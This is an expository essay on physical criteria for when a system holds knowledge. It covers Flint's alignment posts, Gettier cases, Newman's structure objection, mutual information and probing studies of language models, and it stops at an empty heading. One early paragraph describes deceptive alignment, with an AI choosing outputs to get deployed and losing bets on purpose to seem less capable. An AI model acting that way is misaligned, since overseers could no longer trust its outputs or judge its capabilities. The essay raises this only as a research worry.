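# Physical definitions of knowledge and the counterexamples to them

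## The problem and the cases used to test answers

A physical definition of knowledge is a criterion for when some part of the world holds knowledge about the rest of it. The criterion can refer to physical states and how they change, but it cannot take agents, computers or beliefs as given. If people and computers meet it, that must follow from their physics. Philosophers of mind, information theorists and physicists have all worked on parts of this question, often while studying something else, such as what makes a brain state be about a tree or how much energy a measurement requires.

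In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on AI alignment, Alex Flint (2021) asks what it means in physical terms to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed system. Such a system exchanges nothing with the outside. The region is the part of the system that supposedly holds the knowledge, and the environment is the rest of the system, which the knowledge is about.

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) gave three versions of the puzzle, each containing less that a reader would recognise. The first is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. The second is a board of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The third is a list of numbers that changes at each time step under a transition function, with some subset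 of the numbers as the region. The person testing the claim is not told what the encoding is, where the boundary of any agent lies, or how any computation inside the system works. A Game of Life board contains nothing that looks like paper, ink or a brain, so a test that relies on recognising such things cannot be applied to it.

### What a definition has to do

Flint wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, such that anything exerting goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge according to them. He also wanted the conditions stated in physical terms, with no assumption about how the region or its surroundings are organised. A definition may use words like "agent" and "computer" only if it first defines them in physical terms, though humans and robots may serve as examples.

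He then said he was not asking for practical ways to detect the accumulation of knowledge or to limit it. A criterion that could be checked only by rerunning the whole shipping container a million times would therefore be acceptable as a definition, though useless in practice.

The demand about goal-directed influence rests on a hypothesis. Flint wants to recognise entities that might gain great power over the future, and he supposes that power over an environment requires knowledge of it. This is a plausible empirical claim, but the converse does not follow, since an entity might know a great deal and have no power. Applying the demand also requires an independent way to identify goal-directed influence, and physics has no ready-made quantity for it.

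The practical worry is that large-scale search in machine learning can produce a capable system whose makers barely understand its inner workings. A robot vacuum cleaner might unexpectedly build up sophisticated knowledge of the psychology of the people it lives with, in which case Flint says he might choose to switch it off. Questioning the machine would not settle what it knows, because a system that understood its own training could pick its outputs so that its overseers would deploy it, a possibility that AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment. When a commenter suggested looking at what a system is willing to bet on, Flint replied that a deceptive system might lose money now to look less intelligent than it is. He wanted something that applies directly to the system's internals, and conceded that it may be impossible.

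Flint also had a more theoretical reason for seeking a definition. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer approximating the square root of two and a team of people building a house all converge on a small set of end states despite disturbances, but in Flint's view only the team accumulates knowledge. A good definition might therefore separate agents from other systems that reliably reach similar end states, without first assuming a boundary between agent and environment. He also counts natural selection as accumulating knowledge, because over many lifetimes it encodes features of the environment into the genome, so a criterion tailored to nervous systems would be too narrow.

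### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the proposed criteria use two quantities from information theory. Both start from the microstate, a complete physical configuration of a system: the on-or-off state of every cell on a Game of Life board, say, or in classical physics the position and velocity of every particle in the container. Let *X* be the microstate of the environment and *Y* the microstate of the region, and suppose that every possible value of each has a probability. The entropy of *X* is

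H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and it measures uncertainty in bits, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which value *X* has. The joint entropy H(X,Y) is the same sum taken over pairs of values. Mutual information is then

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

or the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

If the whole environment in the shipping container is a single coin, equally likely to show heads or tails, then H(X) is 1 bit. A camera sets a memory cell to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so across many runs H(Y) is also 1 bit. Only two of the four combinations of coin and cell occur, each half the time, so H(X,Y) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If a broken camera sets the cell at random, all four combinations are equally common, the joint entropy rises to 2 bits, and the mutual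 information drops to zero. If the camera is wrong one time in ten, the joint entropy is about 1.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

These figures describe a collection of runs. On a single occasion, a coin and the memory cell next to it have no mutual information. Somebody has to choose which runs to include and how likely each is, because the physics of a single run does not determine either.

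### Three things that "knows" runs together

In ordinary speech, "knows" can mean carrying information, having content, or knowing in the full sense. A state carries information about something when the two vary together, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much they do. A state has content when it represents something as being a certain way, whether or not it is that way. Knowing requires true content and something further that philosophers have struggled to specify.

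A record can carry full information about something and still be false. Suppose the camera is connected to a printer that prints "heads" or "tails", but two wires are crossed, so the slip reads "tails" whenever the coin shows heads and "heads" whenever it shows tails. The mutual information between slip and coin is still a full bit, and anyone who knows about the fault can work out from the slip which side the coin shows, without error. Yet the content of every slip is false, which philosophers call misrepresentation.

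A printer with no camera prints "heads" every time. Its slips are true on half the runs, but they carry zero bits of information about the coin because they never vary. Few people would say this printer knows how the coin landed, even on the runs where it is right.

The slips have content only because English speakers use those words in a certain way. A physical definition cannot just rely on speakers to supply content. To define knowledge and not only correlation, it must either specify the physical facts that give a state its content or come with an explanation of why it can do without content.

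Flint uses "knowledge" to mean something both informative and ready for action, which does not fit neatly into any of the three. He acknowledged that this usage may stretch the standard meaning of the term.

### Gettier, Goldman and definitions of human knowledge

The definition of human knowledge that 20th-century philosophers argued about most was justified true belief. Under this definition, a person *S* knows that *P* if and only if *P* is true, *S* believes that *P*, and *S* is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, found versions of this definition in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer and showed that its conditions are not sufficient for knowledge.

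In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

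Alvin Goldman's causal theory of 1967 replaced justification with a causal connection between the fact and the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out a simplified version, on which *S* knows that *P* when *P* is true, *S* believes it, and the fact that *P* causes the belief. On this version, Smith lacks knowledge in the coins case because the coins in his own pocket did not help cause his belief. The theory has more trouble with a case that Goldman discussed in 1976. Henry is driving through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to look at the only real barn. That barn causes his belief that there is a barn over there, so the belief meets these conditions, but he seems merely lucky to be right.

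Philosophers kept adding conditions and finding counterexamples to them. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing them: take a justified but false belief that also meets the proposed extra condition, then change the story so that the belief is true by accident. The method works against any extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth. The causal condition does guarantee truth, so the method does not work against it, but the barn case is still a counterexample. No analysis has won wide acceptance, and Timothy Williamson has argued that the project was a mistake because knowledge is more basic than the concepts used to define it.

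Each of these analyses mentions a subject, a belief and a proposition. Epistemologists can take all three for granted because their examples are people, but a physical definition has to specify them in physical terms. On a Game of Life board, somebody must first say which cells make up *S*, which pattern among them is a belief, and why that pattern is about *P* instead of something else. Fred Dretske came closer to a physical definition, though his still includes beliefs. He wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without sophisticated reasoning, and he saw no need for justification on top of a reliable mechanism for producing beliefs.

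Defining knowledge physically does not get rid of luck either. Mutual information is calculated over many runs, so it rules out one-off coincidences. But in the barn case, the apparent dispute about luck becomes a dispute about which possibilities to count. Henry's judgement "barn" carries little information about whether a barn is there if the runs include the facades, and all the information there is to carry if they don't.

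### Testing by counterexample

Flint's method is the one epistemologists used. A definition makes a claim about every possible case, including ones that nobody has met, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats hypothetical cases as appropriate tests. A criterion is too broad if something meets it without having knowledge, and too narrow if something has knowledge without meeting it. The extreme of breadth is trivial satisfaction, where nearly every object passes. Flint tried four definitions, gave up each of them because of a counterexample, and offered no fifth. His cases and a few others come up again and again in arguments about physical criteria:

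- A rock orbits the Earth, and light reflected from the planet leaves microscopic traces of human affairs on its surface.
- The case of a computer that is searching for an object by camera receives the same light as the camera does.
- A data recorder stores everything its sensors register and does nothing with it.
- A thermostat turns the heating on and off as the temperature of a room changes.
- A textbook on Newtonian mechanics sits on a shelf and makes no predictions of its own.
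- A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone has used the map.

The rock, the computer case, the data recorder and the thermostat test for criteria that admit too much, while the textbook and the unread map test for criteria that leave something out. Flint uses the data recorder to object to how a definition ranks knowledge. Under that definition, a machine that merely records everything acquires more knowledge than a person who cannot recall the raw observations but can build models from them and act.

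### What an intuition about a case can establish

Commenters on Flint's opening post disagreed about these cases. Duck_master held that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, and readily accepted that the rock has knowledge of everything imprinted on it. TAG asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. That is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about rocks. If everything meets a criterion, nobody can use it to decide which vacuum cleaner to switch off. Duck_master replied that an object can still lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no relationship with that fact. That is true, but light reaches nearly everywhere, so few facts about an object's surroundings will meet that condition.

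Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, thought it would be strange to deny that the unread map constitutes knowledge just because no one later used it. Charlie Steiner, commenting on that post, suggested that this seems strange because we expect maps to be legible to agents in the environment, so we count them as knowledge before seeing anyone read one. If he is right, the verdict depends partly on who is likely to find the map, so examining the map alone cannot settle it.

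Similar problems arise in the literature on human knowledge. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who thinks he is only guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, although he gets most such questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. There is some evidence that many ordinary speakers agree, even though standard accounts of knowledge require belief. Ernest Sosa accepts that Henry does know he is looking at a barn, and tries to explain away the impression that he doesn't. Other philosophers give verdicts on cases less authority from the start. Edward Craig began with the purpose of the concept of knowledge, which he took to be flagging reliable informants, and defended an account that is open to intuitive counterexamples. Hilary Kornblith considers knowledge a natural kind, so he uses intuition to help pick out the clear examples and relies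 on empirical work for the rest.

If a speaker's firm verdict on a case conflicts with a criterion, that is decent evidence that the criterion doesn't match how the speaker uses the word "knowledge", but much weaker evidence about physics. The word may not refer to any single physical property, and a criterion that fits the word badly may still measure something useful.

Flint can support his verdicts on the data recorder and the unread map by appealing to his purpose as well as his intuitions. He worries less about a vacuum cleaner that has stored videos of its owners than about one that has worked out their psychology, even if the videos contain all the data needed to work it out. The second machine worries him whether or not it ever acts on its model. He would have both reactions even if English had no verb "to know", but they depend on what he is worried about, and an archivist might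 well prefer the videos.

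## Resemblance and shared structure between map and territory

The simplest physical criterion is resemblance, by which a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings. A canvas gains knowledge by this criterion as a painter works on a picture of the surrounding landscape. Flint rejected the criterion because it fails for maps stored in computers. A road atlas in a computer's memory is a pattern of electric charge that looks nothing like hills or roads. If the computer keeps adding correct roads, most people would say its knowledge is growing, but the chip looks no more like the countryside than before.

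Nelson Goodman had made a more general objection in *Languages of Art* (1968), while discussing pictures. Resemblance is reflexive, because everything resembles itself, and symmetric, because if A resembles B then B resembles A. Representation is neither, since a portrait of the Duke of Wellington represents the Duke, but the Duke does not represent the portrait, and the portrait does not normally represent itself. Two cars from the same assembly line resemble each other more than any painting resembles its sitter, but neither represents the other.

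Looking at which thing changed to match the other could restore a direction, but it would also include cases that few people would call learning. A painter alters the canvas to match the landscape and leaves the landscape alone. Similarly, a cup of coffee on a desk cools to the temperature of the room, which hardly changes, and the two become measurably more alike.

### Four towns in four numbers

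A stronger criterion ignores what the parts of the map look like and compares the relations among them with the relations among parts of the territory. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gave a clear definition. Take a set of objects with a relation R among them, and a second set with a relation S. The two have the same structure if someone can pair off their members one to one so that, writing f(x) for the partner of x,

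R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

for every pair x and y. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. Newman's example was a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. Dots are nothing like people, and lines are nothing like acquaintance, but the pattern is the same.

Distances work in the same way. Suppose that Aston, Barton, Carlton and Denton lie along a straight road at 0, 3, 7 and 12 kilometres, and that a delivery robot's memory holds the numbers 20, 26, 34 and 44, one for each town. Then for any two towns

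|f(x) − f(y)| = 2 × (distance from x to y in kilometres)

Barton and Carlton are 4 kilometres apart, and their numbers differ by 8. The rule gives all six distances correctly from four stored numbers. The memory cells can be anywhere on the chip and in any order, because the differences between their contents mirror the distances.

This criterion handles the atlas in the computer. It also allows for degrees of match, and a definition of accumulating knowledge needs something like that. If the robot's third number were 33 instead of 34, three of the six distances would be wrong by half a kilometre, and correcting the number would improve the match.

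Goodman's objection still applies. Every system has the same structure as itself, and if the numbers have the same structure as the towns, then the towns have the same structure as the numbers. The four numbers also match any other four things with the same spacing, such as four bus departures at intervals of 3, 4 and 5 minutes. So structure alone doesn't determine whether the memory is about towns or buses.

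### Newman's four objects and the four pebbles

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can infer only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman replied that the claim that the world has a certain structure with respect to some relation or other is almost empty. If we can choose the relation freely, any collection with the right number of members has that structure, so we learn from the claim only how many objects there are.

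Four pebbles from a beach can be given exactly the structure of the four towns. We assign one pebble to each town and define a relation, "3-apart", that holds only between the Aston pebble and the Barton pebble. We then define "4-apart" as holding only between the Barton and Carlton pebbles, and so on for all six distances. All 24 ways of assigning the pebbles work, and the same method would work for four towns on another continent.

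Newman showed that excluding relations that are mere lists of pairs doesn't help much. He called such a relation fictitious, meaning that its only property is that it holds between the objects it does hold between. In his example, four objects are named *a*, α, β and γ, and the desired structure links the first to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces that structure, and it is real, although trivial. The defender must then separate trivial relations from important ones, but someone who knows only which objects a relation links has no basis for judging its importance.

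Restricting the relations to physical quantities does not fix this either. Suppose the pebbles weigh 10, 20, 30 and 40 grams. For a pebble of mass *m* grams, let

n = m/10 − 1 and g = n(n + 5)/2

The four pebbles then have *g* values of 0, 3, 7 and 12, and the differences between those values are the distances between the towns in kilometres. "Differs by 3 in *g*" is a relation defined entirely in terms of mass. Less tidy masses would require a messier formula, but for any four different masses there is a polynomial of degree three or less that gives the right values. A criterion that asks only for some physically definable relation to mirror the territory therefore suffers from trivial satisfaction. (Hilary Putnam's later argument that a rock runs every program relies on a similar freedom of choice.)

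Historians disagree about whether Russell conceded Newman's objection. The usual reading is that he did, in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, but Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter.

Newman himself suggested accepting that we know one relation directly, which he called causal proximity, and counting only structure with regard to that relation. This excludes the pebbles, since the relation is fixed before anyone looks for a match. Newman thought this repair would damage Russell's position, because if we can know one thing about the world that is not structural, it is hard to see why we could not know others. That objection does not apply to a physical definition, which does not limit what is knowable to structure. The difficulty for a physical definition is that no single relation works for every system.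 A paper map uses distances between ink marks, and the robot uses differences between stored numbers.

### Relations that the system exploits

Philosophers of cognitive science mainly reply to Newman by letting the system itself pick out the relation. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea requires that later processing in the system be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter for the tasks the system performs. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, where some cells fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use the resulting sequences to choose a route. The positions of the cells in the brain do not form a map, and Shea's account does not require them to.

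The delivery robot passes this test if it subtracts one stored number from another to calculate how much battery charge a trip needs. Its behaviour then depends on the differences between the numbers, which match distances that affect whether it arrives. The pebbles fail because nothing on the beach responds to *g*.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that the match between map and territory can itself cause success, and that one can test this by changing the match. If the robot's third number is changed from 34 to 30, the calculated distance from Barton to Carlton falls from 4 kilometres to 2, so the robot sets out with too little charge. If worse matches generally lead to worse performance, that is good evidence that the robot relies on the match. The example also shows what structure contributes beyond use. The robot can plan a trip between two towns it has never travelled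 between, because it can calculate the distance from numbers it already holds.

The reply nevertheless concedes a lot to criteria based on use, which define knowledge by a certain influence on action. If the robot's memory chip is moved to a drawer of spare parts, its physical state and its match with the towns stay the same, but no processing exploits them. Someone who requires actual exploitation must say that the chip no longer represents the towns, and that the coastal map that sank with its ship before anyone used it doesn't represent the coast either.

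If a definition requires only that some possible system *could* exploit the relation, as a sailor could have used the map, the pebbles still count as a map, because somebody could build a robot that weighs them, computes *g* and plans its trips accordingly. To exclude the pebbles, the definition has to limit which systems count as readers.

### Places and dates in language models

Trained networks offer a less artificial case. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) at the last piece of each name. They then trained a probe, a small model that estimates a property of the world from a network's activations, to predict each place's latitude and longitude.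 Their probe could only take a weighted sum of the activations.

The probe reached an R² of 0.91 on names it had not been trained on, for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. The same method gave 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

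Newman's objection is much weaker here than in the pebble example. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights to fit the data, but they allowed only weighted sums and tested them on new names. The formula for *g*, by contrast, would almost certainly fail on a fifth pebble and a fifth town.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a subtler version of the objection themselves. The model might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then score very well by learning a latitude and longitude for each country, but the arrangement of the countries would be in the probe and not in the model. To check, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving a place's country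 out of training raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model itself has spatial features.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis but replaced the network with something much simpler, static word vectors. Each vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name and trained the same kind of probe on the same places. Two places that share a name have the same average, so he also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which already specify which place is meant. The table gives his results for the 5,984 test places that have an article vector. The last column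 is the correlation between predicted and true positions within a country.

| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
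| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Llama-2 is clearly better than the static vectors, especially in median error. But a high R² does not require a detailed map. On the full set of places, a predictor that is given each place's country and guesses that country's average position reaches about 0.96. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This result is compatible with the partial success on missing countries, since a missing country still has neighbours in the training data.

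Llama-2's activations also seem to contain some structure finer than country membership. After Barenholtz removed everything in them that country membership could predict linearly, R² fell to almost nothing, but a new probe still ordered places within countries with a correlation of about 0.54. He did not test the 70-billion-parameter version, and Llama-2 is now old, so the limits he found may not hold for current models.

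Some of the probes' score comes from the spelling of place names. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the coordinates from short strings of letters in the names, without any language model, and got an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York City. The published probes explain 63 to 77 per cent of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained for places in the world and the United States. In New York they do no better than spelling, within the margin of error, so the New York scores are no evidence of a city map.

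The static vectors share structure with the territory rather than merely imitating it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces map-like arrangements of places to regularities in how words occur together, with a proof for word embeddings, which include static vectors. If the text people write about places reflects geography, a compressed record of that text will too. By the structural criterion, a downloaded file of word vectors therefore holds some knowledge of geography, even if no program ever opens it.

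Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replied to Gurnee and Tegmark that correlating with space is not the same as representing it. Shea's condition makes this objection testable, because it requires the model's later processing to exploit the spatial arrangement. Probe scores cannot show whether it does, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged. They also intervened on individual neurons and considered the results strong evidence of use, and Barenholtz's comparison does not address that kind of evidence. A direct counterpart to changing the robot's third number would be to shift a city's activations along the directions the probe found and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring towns change accordingly.

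## Mutual information between a region and its environment

Mutual information measures how closely a region and its environment vary together, regardless of how the region represents things. Unlike structural criteria, it does not require someone to choose which relation in the map should mirror which relation in the territory. If Xₜ is the microstate of the environment at time t and Yₜ is that of the region, then by this criterion the region gains knowledge over a period when I(Xₜ;Yₜ) is higher at the end than at the start. Flint considered this criterion after giving up on resemblance, and concluded that a rise in mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to accumulate.

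Mutual information is a property of a collection of runs, so a tester cannot tell from a single snapshot of the shipping container whether the region meets the criterion. The tester has to stop every run at the same moment and count how often each pair of microstates occurs.

Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's opening post, suggested a version of mutual information for single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given r as input. Her measure of how much knowledge of x is in r is K(x) − K(x|r). A slip of paper with an object's coordinates written to a hundred patternless digits scores highly, because a very short program can copy them. A slip with the same digits scribbled by accident scores just as highly. Thompson saw this as an advantage, since one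 could examine an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription got there, but it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. She soon withdrew her claim that the measure reflects how hard the information is to use, because a short program can take a very long time to run. She also noted that the measure's average over many cases is close to ordinary mutual information.

### Finding an object in one of eight places

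Suppose an object sits in one of eight places in the container, all equally likely. The entropy of its place L is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A computer with a camera checks the places in order and, when it finds the object, stores that place's number in its memory M. Until then the memory reads 0.

Before the search the memory reads 0 in every run, so H(M) is zero and

I(L;M) = H(L) + H(M) − H(L,M) = 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 bits

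After four checks, the memory reads 0 in half the runs and each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in an eighth of them, so H(M) = 2 bits. The place determines the reading, so H(L,M) is still 3 bits, and the mutual information is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 bits. After seven checks, the memory reads 0 only when the object is in the eighth place, so the mutual information is already 3 bits and the eighth check doesn't increase it.

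These figures stay the same if the computer stores the numbers backwards or in a code that its designers have forgotten, since relabelling the readings one to one does not affect mutual information. The criterion can therefore count an atlas stored as electric charge as knowledge.

Goodman's point about symmetry still applies, because I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X). We can take either the computer or the rest of the container as the region, and it gains 3 bits about the other. By this criterion, whenever a scientist learns something about the universe, the rest of the universe gains just as much knowledge about the scientist.

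A rise in mutual information may not even be necessary for knowledge. If the object sat in place five in every run, H(L) would be zero, and no machine could carry information about where it was. The laws of physics are also the same in every run of the container, so by this measure neither a textbook on Newtonian mechanics nor a student who has mastered it carries any information about them. Including runs with different laws would mean including runs of a different physical system. Duck_master defended mutual information as the definition of knowledge about the world, but for facts like 1 + 1 = 2 he looked instead at how an agent answers questions and places bets.

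### The computer's case and the orbiting rock

Light from the object reaches the computer's case as well as the camera. A photon that hits the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and which atoms it affects depends on where the light came from. If the pattern of changes is different for each of the eight places, the microstate of the case carries 3 bits about the object's place, as many as the memory does.

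The case cannot carry more information than the computer about this question, because only 3 bits are available. It may carry much more about the environment as a whole. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* show. Three memory cells, each read as on or off, can therefore carry at most 3 bits about anything. A steel case weighing a few kilograms has more than 10²⁵ atoms, so its limit is far higher.

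Flint's rock in orbit is the same case on a larger scale. The rock gains a huge amount of mutual information with human affairs, but nothing we would ordinarily call learning takes place. Mutual information is never negative and is zero only if the two variables are statistically independent, so any interaction that leaves two previously independent objects even slightly correlated increases it. Almost any object therefore satisfies the criterion trivially. Flint's diagnosis was that the criterion leaves out whether the information is useful and accessible.

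### A rock as a perfect map of itself

A system can also learn about itself. Flint's example is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. If X is the microstate of the computer, the pair (X,X) has no more entropy than X alone, so

I(X;X) = H(X) + H(X) − H(X) = H(X)

The computer has all the information about itself both before and after it draws the diagram, and so does a rock. This quantity, H(X), can change over time, although Flint took it to be constant. When a rock warms in the sun, more microstates become available to it, so its entropy rises, and by this measure so does its self-knowledge. If the microstate includes exact positions and velocities, which vary continuously, then I(X;X) is infinite unless we choose a finite level of precision.

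Measuring the mutual information between the region and the whole system doesn't help. If Y is the region and X is everything else, then I(Y;(X,Y)) = H(Y), however Y is related to X. A region that determines its environment differs in I(X;Y) from one that is independent of it, but this difference disappears once the region is included in what the knowledge is about. One commenter thought the equation must be wrong because the two regions differ.

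The same commenter suggested that some part of the computer must be accumulating knowledge about the whole. Across runs in which the processor has different circuits, the mutual information between the memory that holds the diagram and the rest of the computer does rise as the diagram is drawn up. But someone has to specify which part is the memory, and one half of a rock also carries information about the other half. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, instead considered the mutual information between a machine's digital state and its full microstate. A commenter pointed out that the microstate determines the digital state, so this is just the entropy of the digital state. Flint agreed that he had not solved the problem.

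### Reasoning cannot raise the measure

Suppose the computer has stored pictures S of the container and works out a conclusion C from them without looking again. C then depends on the place L only through S. The data processing inequality states that in any such chain

I(L;C) ≤ I(L;S)

The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(L;S|C), which is the information that S adds about L for someone who already has C. We can split the information that S and C together carry about L in two ways:

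I(L;S,C) = I(L;S) + I(L;C|S) = I(L;C) + I(L;S|C)

Anyone who has the pictures learns nothing more about the place from a conclusion drawn from them, so I(L;C|S) is zero. I(L;S|C) cannot be negative, so I(L;C) cannot exceed I(L;S). Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory, gives the moral that "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". *Quantum Data Processing* (Ahlswede and Löber, 2001) proves a corresponding inequality for a received quantum state.

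Processing does not always lose information. Xie gives the example of a bent coin with an unknown probability of landing heads. Someone who tosses it a hundred times and keeps only the number of heads has discarded the order of the tosses, but has lost no information about that probability. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, though it carries less information about the individual tosses than the full list does.

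This is a problem for a theory of knowledge. Suppose we seal the computer in a lightproof box with a year's worth of pictures, and it works out from them how the people in the pictures choose where to put things. It seems to have learned a great deal, but the mutual information between the box and the outside world has not risen. If the computer deletes the pictures to make room for its conclusions, the mutual information will probably fall. Because reasoning cannot raise this measure, a data recorder scores at least as high as any machine that reasons from the same recordings.

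A defender can reply that the sealed computer had the knowledge from the start and only made it easier to use. That reply implies that a detective who has seen all the clues already knows who committed the crime, even before working it out.

A better reply is to choose a smaller region. The register that will hold the computer's answer carries no information about the object's location at first, and 3 bits after the computer has processed the pictures. The inequality allows this because the register receives its information from elsewhere in the box. Knowledge can therefore accumulate in the register even though none accumulates in the computer as a whole. This captures some of what reasoning does, but choosing the register requires knowing where the machine stores its answers, and the person testing Flint's shipping container is not supposed to need that information.

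### The encrypted record

Suppose now that the computer encrypts its finding. It picks a key K from 0 to 7 at random, adds it to the number of the place (counting place 8 as 0), subtracts 8 if the total is 8 or more, and prints the result. If the object is in place 5 and the key is 6, it prints 3 on the slip. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad if nobody uses the key again.

Someone who sees the 3 but not the key cannot rule out any of the eight places, because each has exactly one key that produces a 3. The slip alone therefore carries 0 bits about the place. The key alone also carries 0 bits, since the computer picked it without regard to the place. Together they carry all 3 bits, because subtracting the key from the ciphertext (the encrypted number) gives the place.

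If the places are equally likely and the key is independent of them, the ciphertext carries 3 − H(K) bits about the place. The table applies this formula to four assumptions about how the computer picks keys.

| Keys that occur across the runs | H(K) in bits | Information in the ciphertext about the place, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7, equally often | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 and 6, equally often | 2 | 1 |
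| 0 and 4, equally often | 1 | 2 |
| Always 6 | 0 | 3 |

One slip of paper with a 3 on it, from a run in which the key was 6, is compatible with the first, second and fourth rows. The ink doesn't determine which row applies. That depends on which other runs we count, and our choice can change the answer from no knowledge to complete knowledge.

The criterion as originally stated compares the region with its whole environment, which includes both the object and the key if the key is outside the region. The object's place and the key together determine the ciphertext, so the slip carries 3 bits about its environment even in the first row, where it carries none about the object's place. A region can therefore have high mutual information with its environment without carrying information about anything anyone wants to know.

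### Noise and coarse measurement

Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, defended mutual information against the computer case counterexample by comparing the marks on the case to a message encrypted with a one-time pad. He argued that someone uncertain about the many other factors affecting how photons mark the case should regard the marks as noisy, just as a ciphertext looks like noise to someone without the key. If so, the case has little mutual information with the object's position. Varma accepted that an observer who was more certain about those factors would see the marks as accumulating knowledge, as happens with photographic film.

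Noise can destroy information. Suppose a mark has two possible states, and each later disturbance has a 10 per cent chance of flipping it. A stronger form of the data processing inequality, which MIT OpenCourseWare also gives, implies that the mark keeps at most 64 per cent of its information through each disturbance. If it started with one bit, it has less than 0.0002 bits after 20 disturbances.

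But the case has a great many marks. Suppose we only want to know whether the object is in the left or right half of the container, and each mark indicates the correct half 51 per cent of the time. One mark carries about 0.0003 bits. If the errors are independent, a reader who goes with the majority of 100,000 marks will be wrong less than once in a billion, so together the marks carry almost the full bit. A one-time pad resists this kind of averaging because its key is as random as the message it hides. Varma's reply works only if the noise is like that key or strong enough to overwhelm all the marks together, and ordinary light falling on steel guarantees neither. The reply also makes a rock's knowledge depend on somebody's uncertainty about the rock's surroundings.

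Other commenters proposed ignoring fine detail. Shifting a few atoms would ruin the rock's record of human history, but a similar change to a ship would not affect the map it draws of the coastline. If we measure only the case's weight and temperature, its 3 bits will normally disappear, while the computer's memory cells will still be clearly on or off. Duck_master similarly said that a rock knows about human affairs as a quantum object but not as a macroscopic one.

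Coarse measurement is a form of processing, so it can never raise mutual information, and it removes most of the absurd cases. But it is hard to choose how coarse the measurement should be. One too crude to register a change of a few atoms would miss the difference between DNA bases, and so miss the information in the genome, which Flint counts as a store of knowledge. Coarse measurement also still detects useless records that are large and robust. If the object is a lamp that fades the paint on whichever part of the case is nearest, the case may carry 3 bits about the lamp's position that anyone can see.

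### Accepting that rocks know a little

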